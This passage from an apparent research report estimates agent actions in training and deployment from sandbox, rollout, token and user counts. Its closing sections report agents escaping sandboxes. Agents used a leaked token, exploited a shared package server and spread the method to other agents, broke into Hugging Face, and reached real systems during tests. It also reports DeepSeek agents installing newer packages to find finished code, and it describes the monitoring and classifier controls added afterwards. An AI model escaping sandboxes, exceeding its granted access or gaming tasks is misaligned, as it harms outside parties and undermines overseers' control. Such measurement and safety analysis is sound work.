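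The same two weeks of training could be counted as 0.5 million, 1.2 million or 1.6 million episodes, depending on which column someone uses. The last two columns add up to 3.1 million, the total number of sandboxes that Amazon reports. The best count of episodes is the 1.24 million sandboxes for rollouts, because an agent needs a sandbox before it can do anything.

Grading causes the largest overcount. When an agent finishes, the trainer copies its changes into a separate sandbox and runs the tests there, sometimes using two sandboxes for one rollout. The agent's code runs during the tests, but the model makes no further tool calls. Grading sandboxes were 60% of the total, so counting every sandbox as a rollout would overstate the number of rollouts by a factor of 2.5. If there are at least twice as many sandboxes as finished rollouts, the count usually includes grading sandboxes.

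Retries explain most of the gap between attempts and rollouts. In campaign D, 69.5% of attempts obtained a sandbox. Twelve of the 39 runs had trouble with the software that admits new sandboxes to the shared machines, and their logs recorded every retry as a new attempt. In the other 27 runs, 99.7% of attempts obtained a sandbox. An attempt without a sandbox takes no actions, so including it inflates the count. When this error occurs, a few runs tend to have far more attempts than sandboxes, while the two numbers nearly match in the rest.

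The recipe, by contrast, gives too low a count. In campaigns A and B, agents used nearly 1.6 times as many sandboxes as it predicts, and in D they used 1.9 times as many. Amazon's trainer chose groups partly by how much their rewards varied, so it probably left out many finished groups that the model could not learn from. Rollouts still in progress at the end and tests on held-out tasks would add a few more sandboxes.

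Discards can't easily explain the factor of about seven in campaign C. Each of its runs used 64 chips, compared with 16 elsewhere, and each update may have used more than the usual four tasks. If discards were as common as in campaign A, each update would have used about 145 rollouts instead of 32. A total calculated from the usual batch size can therefore leave out a large share of the rollouts.

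The two methods agree when little goes wrong. Amazon made 20 updates in a short run to check the current version of the system. The expected number of rollouts from the recipe was 640, and the run completed 640 gradings and created 1,281 sandboxes, almost exactly two per rollout.

The records also allow a rough check on peak sandbox use. In the campaigns whose costs Yan and colleagues estimated, agents used 3.30 to 3.75 hours of sandbox time for each hour of chip time. If that ratio held for all 21,407 chip-hours, the average rollout lasted 3.4 to 3.9 minutes. Campaign D's rollouts would then have occupied an average of about 500 to 570 sandboxes over its 82.7 hours, about a third of its peak of 1,728.

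Amazon's headline peak of 11,858 simultaneous sandboxes is higher still, but it comes from a separate scaling exercise in which each sandbox had a twentieth of the usual processor allocation. Using that peak in the formula with rollouts of 3.4 to 3.9 minutes would give more than 4 million rollouts a day, whereas the 122 runs averaged fewer than 90,000.

L also depends on when the system releases a sandbox. During these campaigns, Amazon's trainer released the agent's sandbox before grading, but a later version keeps it until grading ends. Sandboxes are therefore occupied for longer on average, even though the number of actions is the same.

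### Actions within each rollout

The average number of actions per rollout, k, is harder to find than the number of rollouts. A token limit can help rule out values that are too high. Most of the Amazon runs allowed 16,384 tokens after the prompt. Fifty actions would leave about 330 tokens for each, including the model's reasoning, so the average was probably below 50. With an illustrative average of 20, the 122 runs would have involved about 25 million actions.

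Another route is to estimate how often an agent acts. Let τ be the average time between actions in a working sandbox. A rollout of length L then has L ÷ τ actions, and the length cancels:

N₁ = (S × D ÷ L) × (L ÷ τ) = S × D ÷ τ

In the example with 32,000 sandboxes, each agent takes 50 actions in 30 minutes, or one every 36 seconds, so together the agents take about 77 million actions a day. If rollouts doubled in length and the agents kept the same pace, the number of rollouts would halve but the number of actions would stay the same. An outsider who knows S and τ can therefore estimate the number of actions without knowing where one episode ends and the next begins.

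The model's speed mostly determines τ. In samples from two of Amazon's campaigns, sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their lifetimes waiting for the model to generate its next action. Faster chips alone would therefore raise the number of actions per sandbox per day.

Some published averages count turns (single outputs from the model), which, like Cursor's steps, can each contain several tool calls. The MAI-UI Team's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an Alibaba model that operates phones, computers and browsers, and can click, type and run a command in a single turn. On computer tasks, over 40% of its turns contain more than one action. If 40 of a rollout's 100 turns contain three actions each and the rest contain one, the rollout has 180 actions, 80 more than its number of turns.

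Long rollouts can also lose part of their record. Meituan's model can consider only a limited amount of text at once. In the method that worked best in Meituan's tests on web research, the system summarises earlier tool results when the text grows too long. If the attempt runs past a set number of turns, the system discards the history and starts again from the original question. Counting only the tool calls in the final text would miss those made before the restart.

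DeepSeek's earlier training system created the opposite risk. When a job lost its chips partway through a rollout, the system later replayed a log of the agent's commands to restore its place, reusing the recorded results of commands that had already finished. Counting those log entries again would double the action count for that part of the rollout.

### Experiments and other omitted rollouts

A count based on one released model leaves out the experiments behind it. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, by Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), shows the scale of such experiments unusually clearly, although most of the work concerns supervised training, in which a model imitates recorded examples. The final dataset has 100,000 examples of an agent at work. To choose task sources, the researchers tried 95 and had a stronger model generate 10,000 examples for each by acting in sandboxes. This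 stage alone implies about 950,000 rollouts, more than nine times the number in the final dataset.

The researchers then trained a small model on each set and tested it on 289 tasks, three times per task. That adds 867 evaluation rollouts per model, or about 82,000 for the 95 sources. The rollouts that produced the examples involve no reinforcement learning, but their purpose was to train a model, so it makes sense to list them separately beside the training count.

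Amazon's sandbox service also handled more than the 122 runs. Between late July and mid-October, about ten other users ran at least 299 jobs on it, one of them with as many as 896 chips. At DeepSeek, agents build many of the practice environments themselves, by installing software and saving the result for other agents to train in. They do this on the same machines used for training, and descriptions of training runs may leave it out.

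Compute can be used to estimate roughly how many rollouts are missed by counting only final runs. Final training runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of R&D compute at the three companies that Denain and Wu examined. If experiments produced as many rollouts per unit of compute as final runs, a developer with 8.19 million rollouts in its final run would have had between 36 million and 85 million in all. The rate could easily differ, because some experiments involve no agents and others consist almost entirely of agent rollouts. When a count leaves out experiments, there is usually a gap between the compute the developer bought and the much smaller amount its published runs could have used.

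### What published figures add up to

The table lists the main figures, including some from runs discussed earlier. Its last column gives the information an outsider would still need to calculate the number of training actions in each row.

| Developer or study | Date | Environments at once | Rollouts | Actions per rollout | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, from Yan and colleagues | October 2026 | 1,728 at the peak of one campaign | 1.24 million in 122 runs | — | Average number of actions |
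| DeepSeek, from Huang and colleagues | 2026 | Up to 32,000 requested by one job; about 380,000 at peak in one unit | About 3 million sandboxes a day in one unit, for all purposes | — | Share used for training; average number of actions |
| Meituan, from the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* | 2026 | Up to 32,000 | — | — | Updates and batch size, or average use and rollout length |
| Alibaba, from the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* | 2026 | About 10,000 | — | Some over 100 steps | Average length; number of rollouts |
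| Open research, from Raoof and colleagues | 2026 | — | About 950,000 in one stage of experiments, for supervised training | — | Average number of actions; reinforcement learning runs |
| Cursor, from the *Composer 2 Technical Report* | 2026 | Hundreds of thousands | — | — | Average use; time between actions |
| Chen and colleagues | 2026 | — | About 1,280 launched per update in one run | 20 rising to 51 in one run; 12 in another | Number of updates |

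DeepSeek's figure of 3 million sandboxes on a typical day comes closest to supporting an annual estimate for a large developer. The share of these sandboxes that host rollouts could be as low as Amazon's 40% if DeepSeek also grades in separate sandboxes, or nearly 100% if the tests run in the agent's own sandbox, as in an example from Huang and colleagues. If the 3 million figure is representative of the year and each rollout takes 50 actions, one unit would host between 22 billion and 55 billion actions a year.

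That range leaves out the uncertainty in k. With 20 actions per rollout, the lower figure would be 9 billion, and with 200 the upper one would be about 220 billion. The estimate also combines training with evaluation and the building of environments, and DeepSeek has several units. Starting with DeepSeek-V4.1, each rollout has a separate container to manage it as well as the agent's sandbox. If the daily total includes both, the number of rollouts is lower.

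Still, an estimate of tens of billions of actions a year is plausible given what they would cost to generate. At the earlier rate of 200 to 2,000 actions per dollar, 22 billion to 55 billion actions would cost between $11 million and $275 million. For comparison, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute in the first three quarters of 2025.

### What closed laboratories disclose

The largest American laboratories disclose much less about their training. OpenAI has said that it reviewed "millions of model rollouts", which is perhaps the closest a frontier developer has come to giving a public count. The figure excludes any rollouts OpenAI didn't review, and it doesn't separate training from evaluation or show how many actions each rollout contained.

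The figure of "millions" works better as a lower bound on OpenAI's annual total, and probably a very low one. Amazon's 122 runs produced 1.24 million rollouts in two weeks with a mid-sized model and at most 432 chips at once. A frontier laboratory with far more chips could pass a few million rollouts in a short time on experiments alone. Treating "millions" as the annual total could therefore understate OpenAI's training actions by orders of magnitude.

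A developer could give outsiders a good estimate of its agents' actions without revealing its training methods by publishing only the average number of sandboxes in which agents were working and the average time between actions in each. If a developer kept 100,000 sandboxes in use throughout the year, with an action in each every 36 seconds, its agents would take about 88 billion actions. Cursor's statement that it runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes suggests that a large developer could reach this level, but one that did so for only a tenth of the year would have a tenth as many actions.

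### Longer rollouts in more environments

Both the number of environments and the length of rollouts seem to be growing. Amazon's team first used a managed service with a default limit of 1,000 simultaneous sessions, and later needed 1,728 rollouts running at once for a single campaign. Alibaba extended its reinforcement learning to rollouts of more than 100 steps and ran about 10,000 environments in parallel to keep training fast. In Chen and colleagues' run, tool calls per rollout more than doubled as the model learned.

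Developers have reasons to keep training on longer tasks. Customers want agents that can finish them, and practice on short tasks may not teach a model to keep track of its work or recover from an early mistake. Longer examples also seem to teach more. Raoof and colleagues found that keeping the recorded examples with more turns improved the dataset. Meituan relaxed the penalties on long rollouts so that useful strategies could emerge.

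There are also reasons for rollouts to get shorter. Each extra step uses compute, and a better agent often needs fewer steps. Meituan found that starting with easier tasks and moving on to harder ones reduced unnecessary tool calls. On a difficult test of computer use, Alibaba's model needed 21.7% fewer steps per task than Qwen 3.7 Plus and 58.4% fewer than MiniMax M3. But some of that reduction may come from putting several actions into one step, which shortens the rollout without reducing the number of actions. The figures also come from different companies and kinds of task, so they can't give a reliable growth rate.

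If rollouts do keep getting longer, the number of episodes will become a worse guide to the number of actions. Suppose the run with 8.19 million rollouts of 50 actions each is followed by one with half as many rollouts of 200 actions each. The number of actions doubles, from 410 million to 819 million, while the number of episodes falls by half. If agents act at the same pace, the new run needs twice as much sandbox time, so its developer would need twice as many sandboxes to finish in the same time. Average sandbox use would therefore rise with the number of actions even though the number of episodes fell.

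## Counting the actions of deployed agents

Deployed agents often run on customers' own computers, so we can't count their actions by counting sandboxes. But the company that provides the model can see each request, how many people use its products, and how many tokens it serves. An estimate of N₂, the number of actions in deployment, can start from any of these.

### Messages are not actions

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to OpenAI (2025), and the company reported 1.2 billion in September 2026. User counts are a poor guide to the number of actions, because most chat sessions change nothing outside the conversation. Suppose each of the 1.2 billion users sends 20 messages a week, which makes about 1.25 trillion messages a year. If one message in 20 leads the model to make a single web search, the chats produce about 62 billion actions a year, nearly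 all of which only read public pages. Counting every message as an action would make the total 20 times too high.

The same mistake makes the count for coding agents too low, since one request to an agent can set off ten or more actions. If counting messages overstates chat actions by a factor of 20 and counting requests understates coding-agent actions by a factor of 10, the ratio of chat actions to coding-agent actions will be 200 times too high. Chat searches are better listed separately, because adding tens of billions of harmless searches to N₂ would also sharply lower the average exposure share, x.

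### Measured tool calls

The most direct method is for the provider to count tool calls as its models issue them, or to scale up from a random sample:

N₂ = n ÷ p

Dividing the number of calls in a sample by the fraction of all calls sampled gives an estimate of the total. For its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic sampled 998,481 calls from its public API in late 2025 and early 2026, but it didn't publish the fraction. The traffic contained about 10 billion calls if it sampled one in 10,000, and about a trillion if it sampled one in a million.

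The sample is more useful for showing what kinds of calls agents made. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them, and no other field for more than a few per cent. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but at that rate 10 billion calls would include 80 million irreversible actions. Anthropic's own model classified the calls based on the context of each one.

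Sampling individual calls gives more weight to long jobs, because they make more calls. Anthropic lists this as a limitation because the sample doesn't represent the typical deployment, but it is the right weighting for estimating the volume of actions. A bigger problem is that Anthropic can't always see what happens after the model issues a call, such as whether a customer's software executes the financial trades the model orders. Anthropic analysed Claude Code separately, so a full count would also have to include those calls.

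### Users, sessions and actions per session

Without a count of calls, an outsider can start from the number of users:

N₂ = 52 × W × s × m × b

W is the number of weekly users, s is the number of sessions per user per week, m is the number of prompts (requests from the user) per session, and b is the number of actions per prompt.

The best public figures for m and b come from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four prompts, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100, which suggests about 40 actions per session. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to about 12. The number of actions per prompt rose to about 16 in sessions where the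 model made most of the decisions about what to do.

The average session could have many more than 40 actions if a few sessions are very long. Suppose nine sessions have four prompts each and a tenth session has 40 prompts. At ten actions per prompt, the typical session has 40 actions, but the average is 7.6 prompts, or 76 actions.

The number of sessions per user, s, is harder to estimate. Dividing 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people gives 1.7 sessions each over seven months, but that only describes the sample. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so they must have far more sessions than that. If each session lasted an hour, they would average 20 sessions a week.

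OpenAI has published figures for W for Codex, its agent for coding and other work. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) reports that knowledge workers made up 20% of Codex's weekly active users in June. Their sessions may be quite different from a programmer's.

Multiplying a typical user's activity by the number of users can also underestimate the total, because some users are far more active than others. According to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), the 10% of firms that use its AI most generate 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms. Suppose all firms have the same number of active users and the other 90% resemble the typical firm. The average user then generates 1.7 times as many tokens as a user at a typical firm, and the top 10% of firms generate almost half of the total.

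### Tokens served

The third method starts from the provider's total traffic:

N₂ = T × f ÷ a

The number of actions that deployed agents take is T × f / a, where T is the number of tokens served, f is the agents' share of those tokens, and a is the number of tokens per action. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its API handled 6 billion tokens a minute, or about 3.2 quadrillion a year. If agents accounted for 30% of these tokens and used 30,000 per action, they would take 60,000 actions a minute, or about 32 billion a year.

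The value of *a* depends on whether *T* includes the text that models read as well as the text they write. When an agent adds 1,000 tokens to a history of 50,000, as in the earlier example, the provider may record 51,000 tokens, even if it reuses stored calculations. The range of 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per action from coding rollouts doesn't count the whole history again at every step, so it is probably too low to use here. Using 1,000 tokens per action in the example above would give 946 billion actions a year instead of 32 billion.

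If T includes only generated text, a could be lower still. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the model wrote an average of 2,400 words per prompt. Over ten actions, that is 240 words per action, or about 320 tokens if a token is three quarters of a word. The word count may leave out some of the model's reasoning. Even so, because a depends on what T includes, a published token total is hard to use unless the company explains what it counts.

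The share of tokens used by agents, f, also varies widely between groups of users. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI and three universities that compared the use of Codex and ChatGPT. Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens generated for OpenAI's employees. That share would be far too high for the API as a whole, because many customers use the API to translate or classify documents without giving the model any tools.

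### A worked example

The table gives an estimate of how many actions Codex would take in a year if use stayed at its June 2026 level. Only the number of users comes from OpenAI. The other reported figures are for Claude Code, and the estimate assumes that they also hold for Codex.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 5 million | 5 million | 5 million | Reported by OpenAI |
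| Sessions per user per week | 3 | 10 | 30 | Assumed |
| Prompts per session | 4 | 4 | 8 | Reported for Claude Code; high value assumed |
| Actions per prompt | 5 | 10 | 16 | Reported for Claude Code |
| Actions per year | 15.6 billion | 104 billion | 998 billion | Arithmetic |

The high total is 64 times the low one. The low and high estimates of the number of sessions differ by a factor of ten, so a company could reduce the gap between the totals to a factor of about six by publishing its session count.

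All three totals cover only sessions in which a person gives instructions. Anthropic's study excludes non-interactive use, such as agents started by software, and describes it as a substantial share of activity. If automated runs produced as many actions as interactive sessions, each total would double. Agents that other companies run through OpenAI's API would add more.

Token counts provide a rough check on these estimates. If we assume each action uses 30,000 tokens, the middle estimate of about 198,000 actions a minute would require Codex to process 5.9 billion tokens a minute, about as many as OpenAI's entire API handled per minute in October 2025. The low estimate would require 0.9 billion tokens a minute and the high one 57 billion.

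The API total may not include most Codex traffic, so this compares only the scale of the two. The middle estimate seems plausible because Codex was growing very fast. Fortune (2026) reported in early March that Codex was processing five times as many tokens per week as in early February. The high estimate is harder to believe, because Codex alone would need nearly ten times the traffic that the whole API had eight months earlier. Cost doesn't rule it out, though, since at the earlier rate of 200 to 2,000 actions per dollar, 998 billion actions would cost between $0.5 billion and $5 billion, less than OpenAI's estimated inference spending in 2025.

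### Agents that work for the developer

Anthropic has published a nearly direct count of agent actions for its own staff. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures that Anthropic released with its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, and an automatic monitor analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* says the monitor screens every action before it runs, so a decision is probably close to one tool call.

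A billion actions a month is 12 billion a year. The total for 2026 may be lower if use was lighter earlier in the year, or higher if other internal platforms add many more actions. With 30,000 agents running throughout August, a billion actions works out to one per agent about every 80 seconds.

That pace gives another check on the Codex example. An agent that acted every 80 seconds throughout a Claude Code user's 20 hours a week would take 900 actions, compared with 400 per user in the middle estimate. The two figures are reasonably close, although neither input is ideal. Interactive agents probably act more often than every 80 seconds while working, but they also wait while the user reads and types.

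OpenAI reports working time instead of actions. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, OpenAI's research organisation in mid-August used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for each workday of a human researcher. If 1,000 researchers each work 250 days a year, their agents would take about 280 million actions a year at one every 80 seconds, or 2.2 billion at one every 10 seconds. Both figures are well below Anthropic's, but they cover only research staff and depend on an assumed headcount.

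The next table shows how internal use changes the ratio of training to deployment actions for a hypothetical developer. It combines 88 billion training actions (the earlier example of 100,000 sandboxes in constant use), the three Codex estimates, and 12 billion internal actions.

| Deployment actions | Training ÷ deployment | Internal use added to training | Internal use added to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
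| 15.6 billion | 5.6 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 104 billion | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 998 billion | 0.088 | 0.10 | 0.087 |

Internal use matters most when customers use few agents. In the top row, moving it from one side to the other halves the ratio.

Deployment and training are easy to confuse when agents help train models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists launching and monitoring training runs among the tasks the company's researchers give to agents. The command that launches a run counts as internal use, while the actions in the run's rollouts count as training.

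### Overlaps and missing use

Many agents can start other agents, called subagents, to do part of a job. If the main agent makes 10 tool calls, and one of them starts a subagent that makes 30 more, the correct total is 40. Counting only the main agent's calls gives 10. If the session log already includes the subagent's calls, adding the subagent's own log counts them twice and gives 70.

A similar error can occur when people run several agents at once. SmarterX (2026), summarising OpenAI's research, reports that more than 10% of users run three or more Codex agents at the same time in a given week. If each agent is already counted as a separate session, multiplying the session count by the number of agents per user would count some work several times. But if a session means everything a person does in one sitting, b has to include the actions of all the agents.

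Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no log of what happens on other companies' machines. Suppose a developer's agents take 40 billion actions in training and 20 billion through its own service, while other companies run the same model for 180 billion more. The ratio of training actions to deployment actions is 2 if the count includes only the developer's own service, and 0.2 if it includes the other companies too.

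The uncounted use could be large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The likely uses it lists for the rest include running open-weight models, work by smaller developers, and other kinds of AI.

Comparing one developer's training with worldwide deployment would also give a misleading ratio. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share of operational AI compute at about 10% to 15%. Suppose every developer had equal numbers of actions in training and deployment, and one developer accounted for 12% of each total. Dividing its training actions by all developers' deployment actions would give 0.12, even though its own ratio was 1. A worldwide comparison is legitimate if it also counts every developer's training.

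### Growth from 2025 to late 2026

Customers' use of agents grew fast in the first half of 2026. Codex had more than 1.6 million weekly users in early March, which Fortune reported was more than triple the number in early February. By June it had more than 5 million. These figures imply roughly ninefold growth in four months. SmarterX reports less growth over the whole first half of the year, with active users growing "more than fivefold", but it may define active users differently. Anthropic reported that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February.

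Each user also seems to be generating more work. Between February and March, the number of Codex users roughly tripled while the number of tokens rose fivefold, so tokens per user grew by a factor of about 1.6. Among Anthropic's engineers, the number of consecutive tool calls without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2, according to *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a summary of a staff study. Some of this growth may come from a minority of heavy users.

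The longest tasks may contribute little to the total number of actions. In Claude Code, the longest 0.1% of turns (the periods when the agent works before stopping) lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and at least 45 minutes by January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Even if the longest 0.1% averaged an hour, they would add less than four seconds to the average turn. New users and more frequent use probably explain more of the growth in actions.

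Internal use has grown even faster. OpenAI (2026) reports that median use in its research department, measured in output tokens, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Median use rose 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal. Free Press Journal reports that the typical research employee's output rose 124-fold between December and mid-August. The starting point was low, as the median researcher had used coding agents only modestly at the beginning of the year.

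The median researcher's daily use, valued at customer prices, continued to rise in the autumn, from the just over $600 that OpenAI reported for mid-August to $2,400 in October. The October median was 62% above September's. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from just over $7,000 in mid-August to $23,000 in October. These sums may overstate the growth in actions if researchers moved to more expensive models or gave their agents more text to read.

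A broader measure, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity, has grown more slowly. Anthropic reports that this share has more than doubled since late 2025. It covers agents from many developers, so it doesn't depend on the success of one product. But it counts a project once whether an agent makes one change or a thousand, so the number of actions probably grew faster than the share of projects.

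Deployment can't keep growing ninefold every four months for long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025. Agent use can grow faster than that for a while if computing power is moved from chat to agents, or if each action takes less computing power. After that, the supply of chips would limit its growth, as it does for training.

The rate of growth matters because the training and deployment figures often come from different months. In the middle case above, the ratio of training actions to deployment actions was 0.85. If training actions grew fourfold over the next year and deployment actions grew tenfold, the ratio would fall to 0.34. Comparing the new training count with the old deployment count would give 3.4, which is ten times too high.

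## Estimating how many actions can reach outside systems

An agent that edits files on a disposable machine can do little harm to anyone else, however badly it behaves. Comparing training with deployment therefore requires two more estimates for each setting: the exposure share, x, and the catch share, c. It helps to split each of them in two:

x = s × u

c = v × d

Exposure depends on s, the share of actions that agents take in an environment with a route out of the sandbox, and u, the share of those actions that use the route. Catches depend on v, the share of unwanted exposed actions that a person or an automatic check reviews before they take effect, and d, the share of those reviewed actions that the reviewer stops.

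Suppose 10% of training actions happen in sandboxes with internet access, and 2% of those contact an outside system. Then 0.2% of all training actions contact an outside system. If a classifier reviews half of the unwanted ones and stops 80% of those it reviews, it stops 40% of the unwanted ones overall. Developers have published some evidence about how many training actions happen in sandboxes with internet access, what share of actions classifiers review, and how often they stop the unwanted ones they review. They have published almost none about how often actions in those sandboxes contact an outside system.

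A request the agent composes itself counts as exposed here, because it could submit a form or log in to an account. A search that only returns public pages doesn't count, because it can't change anything or extract anything private.

### How agents in training get access

Some tasks need a network connection. An agent learning to do web research has to read web pages, and a programming agent may need to download software packages. At DeepSeek, the training framework sets network permissions for each task. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a sandbox is allowed to download from the main public collection of Python packages but not from its JavaScript equivalent. The platform enforces these permissions by filtering each sandbox's traffic, and it can change them when the task enters a new stage.

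Exposure depends on what the connection allows. An agent that reads a stored copy of a web page can't affect the original, whereas a live connection lets it send requests. In May 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training experiment with approved web access used another person's leaked access token to look for a file. Agents can also use a narrow permission for something the developer didn't intend. For example, DeepSeek's agents installed newer releases of software packages to find finished versions of the code they were supposed to write.

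Developers also leave access open when no task requires it. Amazon blocked outgoing traffic in only the last two of its four training campaigns. The first two account for about 120,000 of the 1.24 million rollout sandboxes, so s was about 10% if rollouts in all four campaigns took similar numbers of actions. Few of the tasks seem to have needed outside access. When Yan and colleagues tested 500 reference solutions, blocking outgoing traffic changed the verdict on only 11.

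A developer's own records may not reveal an opening of this kind. In a separate check at Amazon, 2,546 sandboxes were labelled as having no internet access, but all six test sandboxes among them could reach the internet because the software that applied the label hadn't installed the block. The other 2,540 had the block, so about 0.24% of the total were open by mistake. This figure comes from one check of one system, but few others have been published for this kind of error.

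Similar mistakes affect evaluations. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its models could have obtained internet access, but it didn't publish the total number of runs, so s can't be calculated from this figure. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the runs that led to incidents took place in misconfigured environments operated by outside companies, and that the models were told they had no internet access. An estimate of s based on the tests' design would have been zero.

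Agents can also gain access by exploiting a flaw in the software around them. A sandbox without internet access may still need to contact an internal package server, and that server may have its own connection to the internet. In its August 2026 technical report on the July incident, OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access was not enough when agents could reach and exploit shared services like this one.

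### Why one opening can expose many rollouts

Developers can roughly predict how the access they grant will affect x, because they know how many tasks have it. Access that agents gain for themselves can raise x suddenly. If many sandboxes use the same service, an opening that one agent finds may work for all the others, and agents may tell each other what they have found. At OpenAI, agents shared such findings through the package server itself, for which many research workloads used the same set of credentials.

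Suppose a training run has a million rollouts, one after another, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a way out. If no other rollout can use the discovery, the expected number with a route out is 1. If every later rollout can use it, the expected share is

1 − (1 − e^(−λ)) ÷ λ

where λ is the expected number of discoveries if each rollout searched independently. Here λ is 1, so the share is 37%, or about 370,000 rollouts. That average combines two very different outcomes. In 37% of such runs nobody finds a way out, and in the rest an average of about 580,000 rollouts have one.

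Better sandboxes and faster repairs both reduce the total. Making each discovery ten times less likely lowers λ to 0.1 and the expected number of rollouts with a route out to about 48,000. Even if the sandboxes were no harder to escape, closing each opening before another 10,000 rollouts have started would lower the number further, to about 10,000. Repairs can be slow, however. An internal team at OpenAI noticed some forbidden internet access around 26 May 2026, but the company didn't take the affected service offline until 5 July.

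The chance of discovery can also change during training. If an agent gets a higher reward by using an opening, the update makes similar behaviour more likely in later rollouts. OpenAI found that a model trained while one such opening existed later discovered a different way to use the same kind of service. A value of x measured early in a run may therefore be too low by the end.

### Are research clusters less isolated than products?

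Research clusters may be less isolated than products, because researchers change their systems often and no customer's data is at stake. OpenAI's report partly supports this. The company ran training and evaluation in the same sandbox service, with access rules that varied by workload. Some workloads were meant to have no internet access or tools, while others had limited browsing or package downloads. Research workloads also often lacked the safety classifiers and other safeguards that OpenAI applies to outside customers.

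Published descriptions of sandbox systems show that developers work hard to isolate agents. DeepSeek keeps its sandboxes on a separate network from its training servers and permits only one path between them. For security-sensitive tasks, it offers virtual machines, which provide stronger isolation than containers. Some of its controls on files and internal communication still apply even when an agent has full administrative rights inside its sandbox.

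These systems also have weaknesses. Amazon's agents run with administrative rights in containers that share an operating system kernel, and Yan and colleagues do not claim that this setup would stop a malicious container from affecting the others. DeepSeek can put up to 3,200 containers on one machine, and one of its agents crashed a machine's operating system by running an ordinary file search over too much of the system. Such a crash could disrupt thousands of rollouts without any network connection, but a count limited to outside organisations would exclude it because the damage would be to the developer's own systems.

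Even so, most deployed agents have much more access than this. A coding agent on a customer's computer can usually reach the customer's files, accounts and internet connection. Claude Code includes an optional sandbox, but Anthropic describes it as high-maintenance because users must configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

The claim is therefore wrong about x in most cases. It is more accurate about c, because research workloads have often lacked the checks on individual actions that products have. Research clusters also have more shared infrastructure through which one agent's discovery can spread. By contrast, two customers' agents usually work on separate computers with separate passwords, so a mistake on one computer doesn't give the other agent access.

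### What changed after July 2026

On 20 July, OpenAI required virtual machines for all workloads in the affected sandbox service, cut off their outgoing network access and blocked the shared package server, which it later removed. Its longer-term design allows outgoing connections only to approved destinations. High-risk workloads can reach the internet only through a service that stores copies of pages. Other research workloads can get live pages through the same service with case-by-case approval from OpenAI. Two separate layers of network controls enforce these limits, so one failure doesn't open a route out.

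OpenAI claims that its expanded monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. But someone still has to act on an alert, and in late June, OpenAI's staff traced a warning to an evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic had largely relied on one layer of defence, the test environment's configuration. It had reviewed some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic has since deployed a classifier that blocks escape attempts before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It added a similar classifier to its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, with changes meant to avoid teaching the model to evade it. By the end of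 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or a newer classifier.

Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, in an effort that began before the July incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that this cut off most outgoing internet traffic, which suggests that some exceptions remain.

Anthropic's classifiers raise c because they block commands before the commands run, while OpenAI's alerts mostly lower x by shortening the time that an opening remains usable. Suppose 32,000 agents share an opening, and each takes an action every 36 seconds. They would take 3.2 million actions in an hour and about 3.1 billion in 40 days, which is roughly the time between the first sightings at OpenAI and the shutdown of the server.

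An hour is a plausible response time if everything works, because OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes and gives them another 30 before they must pause the activity. OpenAI's report says staff carry out the pause, although Fortune describes it as automatic. The report also says the company is still building a system to end evaluations if nobody responds.

Neither company has published the share of unwanted training actions that its new controls stop. The controls may also become less effective over time. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic said that monitoring becomes harder as models advance and that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

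### Review of deployed agents

For an agent on a customer's own computer, s is close to 1. Edits to the customer's files persist after the session, so they count as exposed even if the customer can undo them. But many calls only read or search files, and some agents work on a cloud copy of a project, where their changes affect nothing else until they submit them. x could therefore range from a few per cent of actions to most of them. The 0.8% of calls that appeared irreversible in Anthropic's API sample is best treated as a lower bound for x, because most exposed actions can be reversed.

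Automatic checks review only some of these actions. In Claude Code's automatic mode, reading and searching files need no review, and neither do edits inside the current project, which the user can inspect and reverse. A classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. Cursor reports that its classifier needs to review only a small share of actions, because approved lists and sandboxing cover many others. A low review rate doesn't necessarily mean a low v, since these rules direct review towards the actions most likely to cause harm. However, an unwanted edit inside the project would still go unreviewed.

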